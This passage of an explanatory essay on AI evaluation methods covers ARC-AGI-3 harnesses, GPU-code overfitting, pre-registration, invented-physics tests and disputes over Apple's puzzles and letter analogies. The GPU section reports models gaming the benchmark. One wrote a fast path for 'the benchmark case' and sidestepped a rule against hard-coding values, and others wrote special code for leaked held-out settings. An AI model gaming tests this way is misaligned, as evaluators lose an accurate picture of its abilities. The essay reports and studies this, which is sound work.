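| Summarised | Yes | No | 100 | 100 | 11.2 | 41.1 | 63.1 |
| Summarised | No | No | 18.1 | 100 | 14.3 | 13.0 | 36.3 |
| Summarised (adapter) | No | Yes | 100 | 100 | 14.3 | 73.0 | 71.8 |

Replacing deletion with summaries recovered 86% of the average gap between the standard harness and the adapter, without retaining any private reasoning. This fits Astra's result with effort set to none. In SB26, the model scored 100 with all three configurations that summarised and 5.4 with the one that deleted. In R11L, however, the model did badly whatever the harness kept, so something other than memory must have been the main obstacle.

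The contribution of retained reasoning is much less certain. The table shows one run per cell, and Lencevicius had to repeat some runs for technical reasons. Two runs of FT09 on the standard harness scored 58 and 18. Two runs with summaries but no invitation to take notes scored 71 and 18, although the later one had more room for its summaries. Counting the 71 would have reduced the share of the gap that he attributes to retained reasoning from 57% to 35%. He also chose games already known to have a large gap between the harnesses, so the effect is probably smaller in a typical game.

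If lost memory is the problem, it should matter most late in a game. In the foundation's published runs of the same model on all 25 public games, the model completed 83% of the first and second levels it reached with the standard harness and 94% with the adapter. From the fourth level on, the figures were 58% and 84%. But each run ends at the first level the model fails, so these percentages mostly reflect where the runs stopped.

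### A supplied solution or a removed obstacle

A harness can raise a score by supplying the solution or by removing an obstacle to an ability that the model already has. The replay harness supplies the solution. Compaction seems to remove an obstacle, since the model had seen the relevant moves and the standard harness had deleted them. On the public games alone the two can look identical, because both turn a score near zero into one near 100%. The difference should appear elsewhere:

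| What the harness adds | Public games | Private games | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded moves for the public games | Gain | No gain | No gain |
| Strategies for games of this kind | Gain | Gain | Little or no gain |
| Memory that the model lacked | Gain | Gain | Gain, if the task is long enough to need it |

The adapter raised Astra's scores on the private games by at least 36 points at every level of effort, so it did not work by storing solutions to the public games. ARC Prize Foundation publishes results for individual games only for the public set, so outsiders cannot tell whether the adapter helped a little in nearly all the private games or a great deal in some of them.

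For other tasks, the best evidence is a second experiment by Lencevicius. He wrote short office-like episodes in which the model sees a fact early and later has to choose it from ten options. In some episodes the model could look the fact up again. OpenAI's small gpt-6-luna model was always right when the harness kept the full conversation. When the harness deleted old messages, the model was still right in all 200 episodes where it could look the fact up, but in only 15 of the 200 where it couldn't, which is about what guessing would give. A small Anthropic model showed the same contrast, except that it declined to choose once the fact was gone.

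So deleting old messages also hurts performance outside ARC-AGI-3, but only when the model cannot recover the lost information. A model playing a game without instructions cannot look up the rules it has worked out, whereas a coding agent can reopen its files. Retained memory should therefore raise scores much less on many coding benchmarks than it did on ARC-AGI-3.

Stored solutions, by contrast, produced no measurable improvement on new kinds of puzzle with any harness method tested in *Continual-ARC* (2026). These harnesses collect programs and notes while a model works through a long series of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In one condition, a model called GLM received expert guidance, solved 98% of the puzzle instances and wrote everything in the store. A Qwen model then used the store on 100 puzzles of kinds that were not in the series. These puzzles were built from the same library of 160 basic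 functions as the earlier ones, so the store contained material that was useful in principle.

Qwen's difficulty using the harness was part of the problem. Before training, it solved 18 of the new puzzles with a harness and 31 in a simple loop without one. After the researchers trained Qwen itself on the expert guidance, it solved 47 to 52. The training therefore taught it something about the puzzles as well as how to use the software, and what it learned transferred to the new puzzles, unlike the stored notes.

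Most harnesses fall between a recording and a plain memory. Many of those on the community leaderboard have the model write a small simulation of the game, check it against past moves and plan with it. Scientists and programmers also use this general method, but the builders chose it after seeing what ARC-AGI-3 requires, so by Chollet's rule the result is a custom harness, even if it would work well on other problems. Sometimes the model, rather than the harness, supplies the solution. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra only a place to run code, it wrote its own maze solver for one game and then added a program to predict the patrols of moving guards.

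Builders can settle such cases by testing a harness on other tasks. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a harness that writes its own memories, skills and prompt changes as it plays. It had already handled the early and middle parts of two Pokémon games about as efficiently as a hand-built harness, and it scored 20.5% on ARC-AGI-3's public games. It clearly isn't tied to one benchmark, but it is hard to say how much it helped without the same model's score in a minimal harness.

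A harness of this kind may also do better just because the model spends more computing time on each game. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) controlled for this on the public games by including a version of a harness that could not update its memory, and found that letting the harness change during play had clear benefits beyond those of extra computing time.

The foundation's competition tests harnesses on hidden games, using open models that anyone can download. Lencevicius notes that all three winners of its second milestone prize built on the same harness, called the Duck, which carries notes about the game's rules and goal from one turn to the next. Another competitor added layers one at a time to a harness based on the Duck and found that almost none helped. This is weak evidence for the view that a model gains a lot from being able to remember and much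 less from additional human advice.

None of these comparisons can detect lookalike training, which would raise a model's score with both harnesses and on both public and private games. The critic Gary Marcus was impressed that Astra builds explicit models of the games, but his *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) called the robustness of this ability the key open question. To answer it, evaluators would need tests other than ARC-AGI-3, because its games all have fixed rules, a clear goal and the same small set of controls.

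### GPU programs that fit the test settings

A harness can also cause overfitting if it lets a model revise its work in response to the score. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) studied this with programs for graphics processors (GPUs), which developers often rewrite to make them faster. He tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on 22 tasks from scientific computing and cryptography.

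Each run began with a working program. In each round, the model proposed a new version, and the harness checked whether the program's output was correct. The harness also timed the program on a few settings, such as particular grid sizes, and sent the results back to the model. If the new version was faster overall, it replaced the old one. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego timed the final program once on a held-out setting that the harness had never used. The instructions required programs that would work for any setting, and nobody asked the models to exploit the test.

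In 53 runs, the final program was at least 5% faster than the original on the measured settings. In 16 of these (30%), the gain did not carry over to the held-out setting. Gallego examined each case and found four causes:

| Cause | Cases | Example | Speed on measured settings | Speed on held-out setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for the measured settings, slow on others | 9 | Opus 4.7, a cryptographic sum | 8.14× | 0.90× |
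| Wrong results on settings that were never measured | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, a cryptographic lookup | 36.5× | Failed |
| Method that suits only the measured data or sizes | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorting numbers into buckets | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| No room for improvement on the held-out setting | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, a number transform | 1.40× | 1.01× |

In the first example, the parameter *d* was 2 in every measured setting. Opus 4.7 wrote a fast code path for *d* = 2, which it described as "the benchmark case", and left a slow one for all other values. In the held-out setting, *d* was 3, and the program ran slower than the original. The instructions had forbidden building such values into the program in advance. Opus complied by having the program read *d* while running and then choose a path.

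In the last two cases in the table, the original program already ran close to the hardware's limit on the held-out setting, so no improvement could have shown up there. These cases are therefore not overfitting. Without them, 14 of the 53 gains (26%) failed for reasons that count against the program.

Four of the 37 successes also should not have passed. The instructions for three tasks mistakenly revealed the held-out setting, and in these four runs the model wrote special code for it. When Gallego repeated the three tasks without that information, the model no longer wrote the special code. The overall pass rate stayed about the same, so the model had mostly not needed the leak to pass. But in one task, GPT-5.5's result on the held-out setting fell from 2.31 times the original speed to 0.68 times.

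The 37 successes include speed-ups by other models on the lookup task where Gemini's program failed, and these held in a setting with different underlying arithmetic. The held-out tests could therefore be passed, which makes the failures easier to interpret.

The 30% figure is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 44% if the runs are treated as independent. Gallego used one type of chip and one run per model and task. When he repeated three of Opus's runs, one of the original gains did not recur, and in another run the model overfitted again in a different way.

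A secret held-out setting was still a poor test if the model could guess it. In one task, a model wrote special code for a held-out size that it could guess because the size is standard in published cryptography. Two other held-out sizes, 192 and 1,536, exposed overfitted programs because they are not powers of two, unlike the sizes the models had prepared for (256, 1,024 and 2,048).

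## Predictions and failure criteria fixed in advance

All these tests leave the evaluator with choices, including how to interpret the result. GPT-5, for example, solved about a quarter fewer planning tasks when random strings replaced the names in them. Someone who believes that language models can plan may point to the tasks it still solved, while a sceptic may point to the drop. If neither said beforehand which score would change their mind, the result is unlikely to settle their disagreement.

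Evaluators can also keep changing a test until they get the result they want, whether that is a high score or a low one. In the earlier example of 20 equally good configurations that each solve half of 100 items, an evaluator could report about 59% by choosing the best result or about 41% by choosing the worst. Trying another configuration may take seconds and cost a few cents, and evaluators can leave it out of the report.

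Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists 31 choices that researchers can adjust in this way. The paper, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, groups them under seven headings. The examples in the last column apply them to planning:

| Heading | Some of the choices | How an evaluator could tilt a planning test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Company, version, randomness settings, output limit | Set a limit too short for long plans |
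| Harness | Memory, tools, number of agents | Allow or withhold a place to run code |
| Prompt | Wording, worked examples, order of instructions | Reword the rules until the score moves |
| Design | Tasks, items, number of attempts | Choose the domains where the model does best or worst |
| Reading the answers | Parsing rules, refusals, retries | Retry unreadable plans, or count them as failures |
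| Analysis | Measure, averaging, statistical test, exclusions | Report legal actions instead of valid plans |
| Reporting | Which models, prompts and pilot runs to mention | Leave out the model that does not fit |

Vaccaro writes mainly about behavioural experiments that use AI agents in place of human participants. Ordinary benchmarks leave evaluators fewer choices, because their items and metrics are fixed. Tests of transfer fall in between, since evaluators often write new items, disguises and controls for a single study.

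To demonstrate the problem, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency for estimates to move towards a number seen earlier. The experiment had 2,430 versions, combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. Scores on an anchoring index ranged from below zero, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. People typically score 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies that all showed human-like anchoring and presented the result as robust.

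Vaccaro's remedy is pre-registration, in which researchers make a time-stamped record of their hypotheses, methods and analysis before the data exist. In the paper's template, researchers give the exact model version, the settings and the full text of every prompt. They also state their main measure, their statistical test, the result that would count as support, and how they will treat refusals and unreadable answers. They disclose how many prompts and models they tried during development. If they plan to check several models or wordings, they list and report all of them. They can adapt the study as they go if they write the rule for doing so in advance, for example that they will switch to harder items if accuracy in a pilot run exceeds 90%.

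### A sample registration

A registration for a planning claim might look like this, with a hypothetical model M and an invented domain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | M can plan from written rules in a domain it has not met. |
| Held-out domain | Canal locks, where filling one lock empties its neighbour. The evaluators write the domain after M's release and keep it offline. A program generates 100 tasks that need 10 to 20 actions. |
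| Model and harness | The exact version of M and the full prompt. M gets one attempt per task, 65,000 tokens and no tools. Unreadable answers count as failures. |
| Positive controls | A conventional planner solves all 100 tasks. M solves at least 80 of 100 Blocksworld tasks of the same length in the same harness. |
| Negative control | M gets the same 100 canal tasks with the names of the actions, but without their preconditions and effects. |
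| Threshold | At least 50 valid plans with the rules, and at most 5 without them. |
| Falsifier | At most 20 valid plans with the rules, although both positive controls succeed. |
| Pilot history | The evaluators tried six prompts on Blocksworld and none on canal tasks. |

A falsifier is a result, named in advance, that would count against the claim. The negative control keeps the action names so that M can still write a plan with correct syntax. The registration also states what the evaluators will conclude from each outcome:

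| Canal tasks solved | Controls | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | At most 5 solved without the rules | The claim holds for this domain and harness. |
| 50 or more | More than 5 solved without the rules | The names give away some of the rules. No conclusion until a new test with arbitrary names. |
| 21 to 49 | Any | The result neither supports nor refutes the claim. |
| 20 or fewer | Both positive controls succeed | The claim is false for this domain and harness. |
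| 20 or fewer | A positive control fails | The test may be at fault. No conclusion. |

With 100 tasks, chance is unlikely to decide the verdict. A model with a true success rate of 60% would solve at least 50 about 98% of the time, and one with a true rate of 30% would solve 20 or fewer only about 2% of the time. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and a reader may think 50 too low, but the evaluators cannot have chosen them to suit the score.

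Registration also lets critics object before they know which side the objection will help. After a score of 15, someone who believes in M might blame the token limit, and after a score of 60, a sceptic might say that canal locks are too similar to Logistics. Either objection could be valid, but the critics could have raised both when they read the registration.

### Registering for a model that nobody has released

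Registration works in psychology because the data do not exist when researchers register their plans. With a released language model, anyone can generate the data in private first and register afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, June 2026) proposes that researchers develop their procedure on current models, register it along with a rule for which future models are eligible, and then run it on the first eligible model released. They cannot tune a prompt to a model that is not yet available, unless they work for its developer or have early access.

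The proposal targets p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result) in research where a language model labels data. To test it, Thomas and colleagues used two tasks where they knew the true answer, so any effect they found using a model would be false. They ran 11 configurations, with different prompts and settings, on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. One prompt suggested that polished wording could be a sign of AI writing. Whenever a configuration produced a false result on one model, they checked whether it produced one again on the next model released.

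| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the model | Did a person or an AI write this review? | On which of these two days did the person eat fewer calories? |
| True answer | 0% by AI, since the reviews date from 2020 | The second day in about 50% of cases |
| What counted as a false result | At least 3% labelled AI | Second day chosen at least 53% of the time |
| False results | 23 | 44 |
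| Did not recur on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 54% to 88% | 58% to 84% |

In the diary task, configurations that had given a false result on the previous model gave another 27% of the time, compared with 24% (44 of 184) for all usable combinations of model and configuration. Tuning on the old model therefore brought almost no advantage. In the review task, the rates were 26% after a previous false result and 12% overall, so some of the tuning may have carried over, although this rests on only six cases.

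The threshold for the diaries was also lenient. A model that guessed would have about a 31% chance of choosing the second day at least 53 times out of 100, so many of the 44 false results were probably luck. Thomas and colleagues note that a conventional significance test would require 59%. Only two of the 184 results reached that level, and neither did so again on the next model.

They also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on March 25, 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had produced false results on the last model before registration, and six of them did not on Grok 4.20. But four other configurations that had not produced false results before did so on Grok 4.20. Researchers who had waited for a newer model without committing to a configuration could have found one of these four and reported it.

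The protection weakened somewhat when Thomas and colleagues assumed that a researcher would always register the most promising configuration, but at least 60% of false results still failed to recur. The figure was at least 50% when only one company's models were eligible, though some of those samples were very small. When the team resampled the diaries to create real differences, a test on the next model detected them about as often as a second run on the same model. The median wait for a new model was about 10 days.

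This protocol suits studies that use a model as a measuring instrument, because a newer model should then give the same answer. It suits claims about reasoning only if they are meant to apply to future models. In August 2024, a sceptic could have registered the prediction that the next model, like earlier ones, would solve fewer than 5% of Mystery Blocksworld problems. In September, o1-preview solved 52.8%, which would have refuted the prediction. This result would have counted against a general claim that language models cannot plan, but it would not have shown that GPT-4 could.

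### Reasoning in worlds with different physics

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) used registered criteria to test whether models can work out unfamiliar laws of nature. In one invented world, force produces speed instead of acceleration (F = mv), so a block moves at a steady pace while someone pulls it and stops the instant the pull ends. Another world follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier things fall faster. In the third, called Decay World, every measured quantity loses 1% of its value per second.

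The model receives 10 to 12 observations in everyday language, without the law behind them, and goes through four stages:

1. **Induction.** It proposes rules that explain the observations.
2. **Formulation.** It rewrites the rules so that somebody else could apply them.
3. **Prediction.** It applies them to five new situations.
4. **Review.** It looks for mistakes in its own earlier answers.

Each stage runs in a new session, and the model receives only its final text from earlier stages. In the induction stage, it may not use certain terms from modern physics, such as "inertia" or "friction", even to say that they do not apply. To pass, it must succeed at the first three stages, including all five predictions. In the first two worlds, its rules must also be well organised.

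Before collecting data for each world, Zhang put the prompts, criteria and predictions in a file and computed a hash, a code that changes if anyone alters the file. Each model had five trials per world:

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 15 |

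In many failures, the models reverted to real physics. Gemini returned to the ordinary law at the induction stage in four of its five F = mv trials. In Decay World, the models always predicted the right direction of change, but 23 of their 60 numerical predictions were the wrong size. Zhang found that they usually treated energy as the decaying quantity and calculated the measured quantity from it. For example, a flywheel that starts at 200 radians per second should slow to about 73 after 100 seconds. If its energy, rather than its speed, fell by 1% per second, it would still be turning at about 121, because its speed is proportional to the square root of its energy.

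The pass counts understate how well the models did at physics. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five F = mv trials and failed three of them only because its rules were repetitive or poorly connected. On physics alone, the three models passed 9 of 15 trials. In Decay World, they got 37 of the 60 numerical predictions right, or 62%. A solver with that success rate on each of four independent predictions would get all four right about 14% of the time, so even with perfect rules it would pass only about two trials in 15 on average.

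Some criteria are questionable too. In the Aristotelian world, the models had to say that a vacuum is impossible, as Aristotle believed, but they could not have worked this out from the 12 observations, none of which mentions a vacuum. Claude failed one trial for predicting that a feather would fall straight down in an airless chamber. Fixing the criteria in advance prevented Zhang from relaxing this one later, but did not make it fair.

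With five trials per model, the differences between models are only weak evidence that one is better than another. If Claude and Gemini were equally good in the F = mv world, a split of 3 to 1 or better in Claude's favour would still occur about a quarter of the time. Zhang therefore presents the counts only as a description of these trials.

Two AI judges, Claude and GPT, marked every answer independently, and their reliability varied from world to world. Their disagreement exceeded 25% in each world, so Zhang's rules required a human audit. In the first audited rounds, the audit upheld Claude's verdict in 3 of 17 disputed cases for Aristotle, 10 of 12 for F = mv and 12 of 18 for Decay World, and GPT's in the rest. In Decay World, GPT often cited forbidden words that were not in the answer or objected to words that were not forbidden. The audit covered only disagreements, so it could not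 catch mistakes that both judges made.

The models also reviewed their own work poorly, reporting no physics mistakes in 22 of the 30 trials that contained one.

The study did not include a matched test in ordinary physics, which would use observations of our own world with the same forbidden words, separate sessions and judges. If the models passed 14 of 15 trials in that test, the unfamiliar laws would be the likely cause of their failures in the invented worlds. If they passed only 7, the procedure would account for most of the difficulty. Zhang's comparison between invented worlds cannot separate these explanations.

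The results for F = mv and Aristotle come from a second round, which Zhang registered separately after adding an instruction to find the smallest set of rules. That instruction raised the number of passes in both worlds. Zhang also registered a prediction that most induction failures in Decay World would come from assuming a hidden quantity such as energy, but this assumption caused only one of the eight. It caused errors later, in the numerical predictions.

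### Protocols for evaluators and developers

In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues offer a general protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations. They argue that developers have a strong incentive to report only flattering benchmarks and comparisons, and that leading companies say little in their recent reports about why they chose their tests or whether they ran others. The protocol is meant for any evaluator, but especially for small teams without established procedures.

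*PREP-Eval v1.0* sets out a protocol with six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. According to its summary, evaluators submit their plan to a time-stamped repository at the end of the third phase, then explain any departures from it in the final report. The protocol is looser than Vaccaro's template. Pilot runs come after registration, and evaluators may adjust the analysis plan when they first explore the data. An evaluator can therefore follow the protocol and still choose an analysis after seeing the results, as long as they disclose this in the report.

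*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for the reports that developers publish with new models. It covers benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Under one criterion, developers should state what evidence would have falsified their conclusion and whether they registered this in advance. Under another, they should state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. For example, a developer that considers its model safe could say that it would have concluded otherwise if the model had matched the average human expert.

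A developer that wants to release a model benefits from a low score on a dangerous task, and weak prompts or a short output limit can produce one. Under STREAM, developers should therefore also report how they tried to bring out the model's full ability. Naming a falsifying score in advance would not help if the test made that score impossible. McCaslin and colleagues stress that the standard rates the report, not the evaluation, so a developer could describe a poor test in full and still score well.

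### Objections to registration

Evidence from other sciences suggests that researchers often depart from their plans without saying so. PLOS Blogs' *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap* describes an analysis by Claesen and colleagues of the first 27 studies to earn a pre-registration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Only three followed their plan or disclosed every departure from it. Fourteen reported unplanned analyses, and only three of those identified them as unplanned. Some departures were trivial, but five studies left out results of analyses they had registered.

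The same article reports that, in a study of economics trials, registration alone made no apparent difference to p-hacking, while trials with full analysis plans seemed to have less of it. This favours detailed registrations, like the sample above, over a brief statement of the hypothesis. It also means somebody has to compare the plan with the paper. AI evaluators could automate part of that comparison, since a program can check whether the prompts and model versions in the logs match the registered ones.

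Researchers could also register many plans privately and reveal only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues reply that the AsPredicted registry blocks near-identical submissions and that the OSF registry eventually makes registrations public. A record that researchers keep themselves offers less protection. A hash proves that a file has not changed since somebody else received the hash, but the owner of a private repository can rewrite its history before publishing it.

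Vaccaro discusses an objection from Horton and colleagues, who doubt that registration is worth the trouble when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because anyone who distrusts the result can run it again. But rerunning the published configuration will usually reproduce the result even if the researchers searched through many configurations to find it. A sceptic would have to try many other configurations, and few reviewers have the time.

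A company may also withdraw or alter a model before the evaluators finish, and by the time a paper appears, its readers may care about a newer one. Vaccaro recommends recording the model's version and the date of access, and keeping complete logs. The next-model protocol makes use of rapid releases, but its eligibility rule has to cover new model families and name changes. The rule must also include what happens if a model cannot produce usable answers, as was the case with two Gemini models in the diary task.

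Registration need not discourage exploration or limit evaluators to a single analysis when several would be reasonable, though some researchers worry that it does. Evaluators can register several analyses and a rule for combining them, such as running a planning test with three different disguises and reporting the average and the worst score. They can also report unexpected findings if they label them as exploratory and test them again on new data. Retesting can change the conclusion. In the placebo-controlled study of self-repair, the advantage of real test results over the placebo reversed in a separate sample of tasks.

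## Disputed failures: when the test is at fault

Researchers often disagree about whether a failure comes from the model or the test. The best way to find out is to correct the suspected fault in the test and run it again. Researchers did this in two well-known disputes, one about long puzzles and one about analogies between strings of letters. In both, the correction removed only part of the failure.

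### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Several of them had also worked on *GSM-Symbolic*. They tested models that reason at length before answering, using four puzzles that can grow without any change in their rules:

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks to another of three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^*n* − 1 moves |
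| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row that has one empty space | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Grows roughly in line with *n* |
| Blocks World | Rearrange *n* blocks into a given stack | Grows roughly in line with *n* |

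The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They had no tools, and most could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and one wrong move made the whole answer wrong.

On small puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model scored close to zero. The reasoning models reasoned at greater length as the puzzles grew, but began to reason less as they neared this size, although most were well below their output limit. Giving them an algorithm for the solution hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve problems.

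Lawsen (2025) blamed the tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He noticed that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, yet the Apple team had counted models as failing these puzzles. He also objected that some answers were too long to write out, and that scoring a full list of moves does not measure whether a model knows how to solve the puzzle.

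The length of a Hanoi solution follows from how it works. To move *n* disks, a solver moves the *n* − 1 smaller ones out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the *n* − 1 smaller ones on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. Lawsen estimated 10 tokens per move:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Fits in 64,000 tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | Yes |
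| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Only if the model writes the list once |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |

Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials. This shows the models could produce the method, but they may have memorised it, since the puzzle is a standard programming exercise. Shojaee and colleagues give a similar reason for not allowing tools.

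In a revised version of their paper, the Apple researchers dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They defended the remaining results by pointing out that the models had begun to fail at Hanoi with seven or eight disks, far below the output limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. In River Crossing, the models mostly failed from three pairs on, even though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

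Lawsen accepts that the failures began well below the limit. He suggests that models cut their answers short to avoid writing too much, and one model's output did include this explanation. But cutting an answer short would not produce an illegal move 40 moves in.

### Repeating the puzzles without the faults

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only River Crossing puzzles that have a solution. The model reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That puzzle is long but easy, because one pair can ferry the other 99 across, one pair at a time, in 197 crossings. The model did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work. It had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two, including the 11-move puzzle that had defeated most of the models Apple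 tested. That failure was therefore a weakness of particular models and not of reasoning models in general.

The Hanoi failure was harder to remove. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, so no reply had to be long, but Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks upward. It also reasoned less per request once the puzzles became too hard for it, which is hard to explain as avoidance of long answers. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) likewise reports that token limits were not the main constraint in its Hanoi tests.

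Splitting up the answer does not reduce the number of moves that have to be right. A solver that gets 99% of its moves right solves 73% of five-disk puzzles (0.99^31), 8% of eight-disk puzzles and almost no ten-disk puzzles. Its accuracy on whole puzzles seems to collapse even though its accuracy on each move stays the same. The real decline was steeper, because the models Apple tested were almost perfect with five disks.

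Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation for the steeper decline. They asked three models for the first *c* moves of a ten-disk puzzle. They labelled the disks in random order to prevent recall, and gave the models a rule that identifies the disk to move at each step. Accuracy still collapsed as *c* grew. Their theory is that small errors in the model's attention (the mechanism by which it picks out the relevant earlier text) build up over a long task until they tip it into a wrong answer. In one simple case of their formula, with *r* as the noise level,

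accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% for 50 moves, 63% for 100, 22% for 200 and 6% for 400.

The general formula fitted most of the results on eight tasks, including arithmetic and reversing lists. This is limited evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers fitted two numbers for each model and task, and a different assumption about how errors build up fitted about as well. An experiment on multiplication supports the mechanism more directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash was prompted to tag each digit with its place value, which should help it attend to the right digits, and it beat the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given an ordinary prompt.

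Random slips explain only part of the failures. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the best strategy for Hanoi and Checker Jumping and asked for each move separately. In Hanoi, with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on any move. If such errors are independent, a majority vote over five answers reduces the error rate to about 0.5%. In Checker Jumping, most moves were almost free of errors, but on larger boards o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time. Voting can't correct those errors, because most of the votes go to the wrong move.

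The hard moves differed from model to model, so they were not simply the hardest moves in the puzzle. Models often got these moves right when made to predict eight moves ahead. With this method, o4-mini could solve puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour (195 moves), compared with 11 (143 moves) when it predicted one move at a time.

The Apple study therefore found that the models of 2025 could not reliably carry out a known procedure for a few hundred steps without help, which is a real limitation for anyone who wants a model to do long, exact work unaided. The result is weak evidence about whether models can find a solution, because Hanoi leaves very little to find once the solver knows the method. The finding that algorithms did not help is also less clear for Checker Jumping than for Hanoi. The study's Checker Jumping algorithm was to try every possible move and backtrack, so a model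 that followed it still had to search.

### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

The other dispute began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023. The researchers gave GPT-3 and university students several kinds of analogy problem. In one kind, the solver sees a b c d change to a b c e and has to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m. GPT-3 matched or beat the students on most of the tests, and the researchers concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without being trained for it. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) later used an open model, Mixtral-8x7B, to confirm the study's effects on number puzzles.

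Critics suspected that GPT-3 had seen similar letter problems online. In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) made up an alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n j r q a, and included it in the prompt. They also moved letters two places instead of one, so if x y l k becomes x y l b, then t n j r should become t n j a. GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right on four of the six types of problem, while students still did well. GPT-3 did much better at removing a repeated letter and at sorting, which require only letters already in the string.

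In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) used 28 partly scrambled alphabets and several made of symbols. On simple problems, people remained accurate while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got much worse. To check that the models understood the alphabets, the researchers asked which letter came just before or after a given one, and the models usually answered correctly.

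Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the new problems also required counting. A solver has to work out how far apart two letters are in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to be bad at this. They tested the explanation in several ways:

- GPT-4 alone solved 21.7% of the problems. When it could write and run code, it did about as well as people.
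- The version with code solved only 22.5% when the researchers told it not to use the code.
- Letting GPT-4 reason in words helped somewhat, but less than code did.
- When they asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were, it was right only 10.8% of the time.

GPT-4 used the code to look up letters' positions, though nobody had told it that positions mattered. In one example, it found that q a h v occupied positions 12 to 15 and that the last letter then moved to position 17. It inferred a rule of adding two and applied it to the new string. Webb and colleagues' 2024 preprint also reports almost the same accuracy in a new alphabet, which makes it unlikely that the model had memorised the published problems. On one type of problem, GPT-4 did not use code to measure the distance, and it got nine out of ten wrong.

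The counting explanation is compatible with Lewis and Mitchell's check, which showed that the models understood the instructions but tested only whether they could name the next letter. To find the rule in an analogy, a solver must first measure the distance between two letters, which is a different skill.

Someone could object that the code turned an unfamiliar problem about letters into a familiar one about numbers. Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve new problems by relating them to familiar ones, and that GPT-4 made the conversion itself. This is a fair reply about GPT-4 with code, but it gives less support to the original claim, which was about GPT-3 alone.

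Counting also does not explain some of Lewis and Mitchell's other results. In the number puzzles, the models did much worse when the blank was not in its usual corner, but people did not. The order of the answer options affected the models' choices between stories, but not people's. Sceptics can therefore still argue that analogical reasoning in these models was fragile, even if Webb and colleagues are right that the scrambled alphabets were poor evidence of that.

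Newer models do much better. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, ran 600 problems at each distance and describe no code tools in their setup:

| Model | Letters one place apart | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
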